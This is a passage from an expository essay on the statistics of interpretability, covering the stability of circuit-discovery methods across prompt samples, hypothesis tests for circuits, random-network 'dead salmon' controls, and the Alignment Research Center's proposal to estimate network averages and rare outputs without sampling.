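| 100 new draws from the same prompts, with repeats allowed | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Redrawing the same prompts disturbed the circuits more than writing new ones did. A draw with repeats leaves out about 37% of the prompts, so it has less variety to average over. The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts about verbs.

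The circuit found also depended on the choice of method. On the task with years, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in one of the Llama models, sharing only three. Yet each circuit disagreed with the network on about 20% of prompts. On the other two tasks, the circuits in that model disagreed with the network on roughly 70% of prompts or more. Their instability is weaker evidence, since a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour might have been more stable.

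Choosing which connections to keep can turn tiny differences in their average effects into large differences between circuits. Suppose a researcher keeps the two strongest of three connections, whose average effects are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30. In a new sample, the last two averages are 0.30 and 0.31, so the researcher keeps the third connection instead of the second. Only one of the three connections is in both circuits, although no average has changed by more than 0.01.

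Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers redraw their prompts at least 100 times and report the overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, but their own average was 0.561.

### What population the effect varies over

Méloux and colleagues also claim that a component's causal effect is a random variable and not a fixed property. They accept that for one network, one prompt, one altered prompt and one scoring method, the effect is a single number that anyone can reproduce by repeating the calculation. It becomes a random variable only when someone draws the prompts at random. The population consists of pairs of prompts, not runs or networks, because the weights stay the same and the decoder's draws play no part.

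Suppose that in the program that printed "Sydney", one connection raises the score of a country's largest city. Its average effect is 0.5 for the 160 countries whose capital is also the largest city, 2 for the other 40, and 0.8 over all 200. Someone who wants to explain mistakes about capitals might care most about the average of 2, and someone who wants to explain the answer about Australia needs the effect for that question alone, which is a fixed number, as the three averages are.

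Only the estimate of an average changes from sample to sample, and it changes less as the sample grows. If the standard deviation of the effect is half its mean, the standard error from 1,000 independent prompts is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6% of the mean. Variation of that size would hardly affect the strongest connections. Much of the difference between circuits probably comes from the approximations and from close calls at the cut-off. The spread of effects across prompts, on the other hand, does not shrink with a larger sample, because the network really does rely on the connection more for some prompts than for others.

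### Better scores, different wordings and mixed circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduce the part of the variation that comes from approximation. The leading fast method, EAP-IG, changes the altered prompt gradually into the original one and averages the output's sensitivity to a connection along the way. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the connection's values at the start and the end. Suppose the value rises steadily from 0 to 4 in the first half of this process and then stays at 4, and the output responds only to the part above 3, one for one. The connection then contributes 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average sensitivity of 5/8 and gives 2.5. The new method, CEAP, multiplies each small change in the value by the sensitivity at that moment and adds up the results, which gives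 1.

They prove that CEAP ranks connections correctly when their contributions simply add up, and that EAP-IG can fail to. The proof does not fully cover real networks, where connections also interact. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. The circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

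Better scoring does not help if the network handles different wordings differently. For GPT-2 small on the verb task, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. A larger sample would only give a more precise average of the two groups' circuits.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher infer that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can word the task in endless ways. That may be too pessimistic, since endless wordings could still fall into a few groups. They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This is similar to Salmon's idea of a homogeneous class, except that the members share a circuit instead of a probability.

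Rai and colleagues show how an average can hide such groups. They deliberately mixed two tasks in one sample. One was addition, and the other was to say what a certain box contained, given a list of boxes and their contents. The figures are for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and each circuit contains 5% of the model's connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
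|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task, so the network apparently uses a different mechanism for each. The mixed circuit works on both, but about 98% of its connections appear in at least one of the separate circuits, which suggests that it combines the two. A faithful circuit can therefore contain more than one mechanism.

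Even within one task, a circuit found on some prompts can fail on others. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, difficulty or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. They propose grouping prompts by which connections in the network matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group.

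Some variation comes only from how researchers measure faithfulness. In one experiment, Wu, Tonin and Cevher searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Most of these circuits scored well on their own prompts, but one seemed to be wrong by a factor of 20. The measure takes the gap between the circuit's and the network's responses to a change of prompt, and divides it by the size of the network's response. A gap of 0.2 therefore gives a relative error of 0.1 when the network's response is 2, but a relative error of 20 when the response is 0.01.

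### Testing circuits and explaining random networks

In an earlier study, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to published circuits to check whether they had the properties that a circuit should ideally have.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full network as the reverse.
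- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the full network's performance.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

Two of the six circuits came from networks that engineers had built from short programs, so the right circuits were known in advance. These two circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing documentation in computer code passed only minimality. The circuits for Mary and John and for later years failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit and 50% from the later-years circuit without making them less faithful. Still, both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections, so they were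 not arbitrary.

Passing the first two tests means only that the tests found no difference or dependence in the data, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The tests also cannot show whether another sample of prompts would have led to a different circuit.

A more basic worry is that a method might find an explanation where none exists. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked activity in parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a large number of locations in the brain without correcting for chance matches.

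Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar results for neural networks. Several popular methods, including some that search for circuits, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one of their own experiments, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the internal activity of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but it also did better than guessing when BERT had random weights. Its performance on the trained network did not differ significantly from its performance on 20 random versions at any layer.

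This result is less strange than the salmon result because a random network still responds differently to different words. A probe can therefore learn which responses go with "awful" and which with "superb". The network's activity does contain information about the review's tone, but that doesn't show that the network learned to represent it.

With only 20 random networks, the test could also miss real learning. If $k$ of them do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

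$$p = \frac{1+k}{20+1}.$$

A trained layer that beat 19 of the 20 would have a p-value of 0.095, above the usual limit of 0.05. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained network did pass the test.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues regard this comparison as a very low bar. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers infer from data as they would infer the parameters of a statistical model. Researchers would have to state which questions the explanation should answer and how much each counts ($\mu$), which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error ($D$). The best explanation $e$ is the one with the smallest average error,

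$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\right],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives.

There may be no single best explanation. Suppose a network has two pathways, either of which is enough to produce "Mary". A circuit with either pathway alone reproduces the behaviour. Testing more prompts of the same kind will not decide between the two circuits. Inspecting the weights will not either, although it does resolve Páez's question about which of several equivalent networks is running. A different test might help, such as switching off each pathway in turn and checking what the network prints. Only an explanation that includes both pathways will predict every result correctly.

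### Explanations as summaries

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) regards the whole field as a branch of statistics. Methods such as LIME and SHAP reduce the function a network computes to a few numbers, just as a mean summarises a list of incomes. On this view, researchers should ask what question they can answer with those numbers, as they would with a mean or a p-value.

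Some explanations pass this test, such as counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output. Feature importance scores do worse, because different methods often give very different scores for the same output and so can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues think researchers should apply the same test to probes and other studies of a network's internal activity.

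They contrast their position with the view that a machine's explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own behaviour, and should therefore lead to trust or general understanding. They consider the resemblance superficial, and doubt that any single statistic could measure something as broad as trust.

Their comparison is useful, but not every explanation is probabilistic. Their definition counts the slope of a network's output at one input as a statistic, although calculating it requires neither a sample nor a probability. SHAP does require a population, because it averages over the values that features might have had, so its scores can change with the choice of population.

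### Estimating an average without sampling

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* sets out the opposite programme, which aims to replace sampling with deduction even when the question is about an average.

The probability of "Sydney" is a simple case. Someone could estimate it by running the program 1,000 times and counting how often "Sydney" appears, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, or calculate it from the scores and get exactly 0.15 without running the program. The researchers want to do something similar for a network's average output over a vast range of inputs, where an exact calculation is usually impossible.

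These explanations are of interest mainly for rare disasters. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the probability of a catastrophe by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied.

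The Alignment Research Center calls its goal the matching sampling principle. Every network design should have an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every setting $\theta$ of its weights should have an explanation $\pi$ that is not much longer than the list of weights. The estimator and explanation should meet three conditions for any tolerance $\varepsilon$.

- The estimator takes about as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, or less.
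- It is at least as accurate as an average over that many random inputs.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

With $M_\theta$ for the network, the condition on accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

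Here $x$ is the part of the input to average over, and $c$ is another part, chosen at random after the explanation is complete. The explanation therefore has to help estimate the average for many possible values of $c$, whereas without $c$ it could just contain the right average.

The researchers have no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example illustrates the idea. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who relied on sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, because the explanation gives no reason to expect an output of 1 on the other inputs.

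Such an explanation might be as long as the network and just as hard for people to understand. It is meant for an algorithm, so it does not have to compress anything, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a good explanation should.

The principle is a conjecture, but the researchers have proved and tested a special case. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple networks with random weights and many units in each layer. They work out how the values in each layer are distributed, using means, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same family, instead of running inputs through the network. For example, suppose a unit's total input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Calculus gives its average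 output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

For a fixed number of layers with $n$ units each, they prove that their best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling when high accuracy is required. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. For eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software is slower than the counts suggest.

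The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event.

The main gap is that these networks are random and untrained, like the controls in the dead-salmon experiments. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not account for, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect to need a record of the training to handle it. The Alignment Research Center had earlier reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the last set of weights. Deep networks, narrow networks and realistic inputs such as ordinary text also remain open problems.

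If the programme succeeded, its results would resemble Hempel's deductive-statistical explanations, but they would not be strict deductions. The theorem limits the average error over many random networks but does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

### Uncertainty about an explanation and probability inside it

An explanation can contain a probability without being uncertain, and it can be uncertain without containing a probability.

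| | No probability in the explanation | A probability in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by deduction | The weights and a draw of 0.87 led to "Sydney" | The scores give "Sydney" a probability of 0.15 |
| Reached from a sample | A certain circuit completes sentences with "Mary" | The program prints "Sydney" in about 15% of runs |

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty in the bottom row, but it does not bring the 15% closer to 0% or 100%, because that figure describes the program rather than the researcher's evidence.

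The difference matters for a suggestion by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard that methods could return a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit. A method might, for example, give two circuits a probability of one half each. The network may use only one of them, and more data might show which. It may use one for half of the prompts and the other for the rest, in which case the researcher should group the prompts before averaging. Or either circuit may be enough for every prompt, which the researcher could discover by switching off each in turn. The network does not use a circuit by chance in any of these cases.
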